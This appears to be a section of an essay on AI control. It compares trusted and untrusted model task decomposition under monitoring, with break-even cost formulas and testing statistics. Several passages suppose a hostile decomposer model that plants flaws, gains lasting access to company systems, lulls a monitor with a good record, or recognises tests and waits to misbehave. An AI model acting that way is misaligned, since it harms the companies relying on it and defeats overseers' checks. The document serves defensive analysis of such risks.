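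Lijo found that pairing a smaller model with a stronger one wasn't worth the cost for writing financial briefs from company filings. The smaller model drafted the briefs and the stronger one checked them. Over 20 sets of filings, no wrong figures got through, but the same was true when the stronger model wrote the briefs alone. The pair cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long. The task was easy for both models and trust wasn't at issue, but the pair would have looked like a success if Lijo hadn't also tested the stronger model alone.

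The same formula applies when the trusted model edits the untrusted model's draft split. Suppose this arrangement finishes 66% of tasks, misses flaws in 2%, and requires editing time worth 2% of a finished task's value. Leaving aside the usual overhead of splitting, it is best for ratios between 2.75 and 4. If the editing time were worth more than 3%, it would not be best at any ratio, so a developer should measure the editing time before adopting this arrangement.

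A developer can add tests for the whole program to any arrangement. Suppose they reduce a finished task's value by 5% and catch half of the flaws that would otherwise ship. They are then worth adding above a ratio of 1.7 if the untrusted model does everything, 2.5 in the untrusted split, and 10 in the trusted split. A fair comparison therefore allows tests in every arrangement, which raises the ratio at which the trusted split overtakes the untrusted model working under review from 3 to 5. Good tests help the riskier arrangement more, at least if they catch planted flaws as often as accidental ones.

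### Rates that depend on the monitor

The formula uses a fixed missed-flaw rate, but a developer can lower that rate by spending more time on review. Lijo works out how much checking is worthwhile when a shipped defect causes a loss of 600 minutes and a defect caught in review takes 10 minutes to repair. If finding a defect takes 5 minutes on average, it is best to check until only about 0.85% of drafts, or 5/(600 − 10), still have an undetected defect. This target is the same whatever share of drafts was defective at the start, as long as that share was above 0.85%.

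If defects took 20 minutes to find, the best policy would let through about 3.4% of them. In this model, a split makes the program safer by making defects quicker to find. The model assumes that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find the defect, but a weak monitor may never find a well-hidden one.

How much a reviewer checks also depends on what it has been told about the author's record. Lijo put wrong figures in 30% of the draft briefs but told an AI reviewer that the drafter erred only 3% of the time. The reviewer looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures than when it was told the true rate, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Telling it to treat the stated record as unverified didn't help. An untrusted decomposer that behaves well for months could likewise lead a monitor that sees its record to check less and miss more errors.

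### Tasks with different stakes

A company may use the same models for tasks with very different costs of failure, such as a payment program and a script that sorts photographs. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) derives a break-even reliability that changes from task to task with the cost of failure. The best of the four arrangements above can also change from task to task. Suppose the ratio is 1 for 90% of a company's tasks and 50 for the other 10%, which makes the average 5.9. If the company has to use one arrangement for everything, the trusted split is best, with an average value of 0.54, even though it isn't the best choice for any individual task. The company would do better to give the first group to the untrusted model under review and the second to the trusted model alone, for an average of 0.64.

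Someone on the trusted side would have to sort the tasks and consider what each program can access, since a photo script that runs on the same server as a payment program may not be low-stakes.

The formula also uses one average loss for both splits, although flaws that a model plants on purpose probably cause more loss than accidental ones. If the average flaw in the untrusted split caused five times the loss of one in the trusted split, the break-even ratio would fall from 2.7 to 0.4, with the loss from an average trusted-split flaw as the unit.

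### Flaws that recur and flaws that are rare

An average missed-flaw rate of 4% can reflect uncertainty about whether the untrusted model is hostile. Suppose the untrusted split misses flaws in 0.5% of tasks if the untrusted model is honest and 30% if it is hostile. With a 12% chance that it is hostile, the average is about 4%, and almost nine-tenths of the expected missed flaws come from the hostile case. Over a thousand tasks, the company would probably have about five missed flaws, but it might have about three hundred. A company that could absorb forty wrong payment runs might not survive three hundred, so the average alone isn't enough to decide whether to use the untrusted split.

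For some harms, a single success is enough. If a decomposer could plant a flaw that gave it lasting access to the company's systems, the developer would care most about the chance of at least one such flaw in *N* tasks:

1 − (1 − *M*)ᴺ

At a rate of one in 1,000, the chance of at least one occurrence over 1,000 tasks is 63%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses the same problem, that risks too rare to appear in a test grow with the scale of deployment. Its forecasts depend on test requests resembling later ones.

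Clean tests are weak evidence against misbehaviour this rare. A decomposer that plants a flaw once in 1,000 tasks has a 59% chance of planting none in 520 tasks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that 520 clean trials barely distinguish a harm rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 44% chance. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 clean audits. The audits must also be able to detect flaws that the monitor missed.

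*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a rule for when to stop testing. After every trial, the rule updates an upper limit on the chance that the next task will show a new kind of failure. The developer can check this limit as often as they like and deploy once it is low enough, without weakening the statistical guarantee. The basic version assumes that test tasks are drawn independently from the same mix as later tasks, and an extension allows for a known difference between the two mixes. Neither version protects against a decomposer that recognises the test and waits until later to misbehave.

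A developer who can't quantify the harm of a flaw could instead set a limit on the rate of flaws. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proposes a controller that becomes more cautious after each loss and less cautious after each safe step, which keeps the long-run loss rate near a chosen target. But the controller has to observe the losses. It would treat a hidden flaw as a safe step and become less cautious when it should become more cautious.

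### When the gap between the models changes

A break-even ratio applies to one pair of models, so a developer who replaces either model has to measure it again. If the untrusted model improves and the trusted one doesn't, the untrusted split will probably finish more tasks, but the monitor will also have more trouble finding its flaws. Suppose the difference in usefulness doubles from 8 to 16 points while the difference in missed flaws triples from 3 to 9. The ratio then falls from 2.7 to 1.8, and the trusted split becomes the better choice for more tasks even though it gives up more work. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of greater capability, in the overseer or in the model it oversees, differs between kinds of oversight, so a developer can't assume that the ratio will always fall.

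### Which inputs anyone has measured

Usefulness is the best-measured input. In the scores Wang and colleagues report for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-Sol, the untrusted split is 12.2 points ahead on one benchmark and 3.7 on the other. If the difference in missed flaws were 3 points, the break-even ratio would be 4.1 on the first benchmark and 1.2 on the second. The scores they report for each model alone roughly indicate how useful the two baselines are before a monitor rejects any sound work.

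Researchers have measured honest flaws and reviewers' errors, but mostly on different tasks and with different models from those used to measure usefulness. Red-team tests suggest that monitors do better with the trusted split, so that split probably has the lower missed-flaw rate, but the tests don't show how large the difference would be on a company's own programs. Nobody seems to have measured how much work it takes to edit a split, or how likely a particular model is to be hostile.

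Each developer has to set its own values for the benefit and the loss. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, which uses a similar formula to choose a patient's position during radiotherapy, says that the profit from a right decision and the loss from a wrong one are usually unknown and impossible to measure. In a company, the people who would have to clean up after a wrong payment can at least say whether preventing one is worth losing more than three finished programs, or more than thirty.
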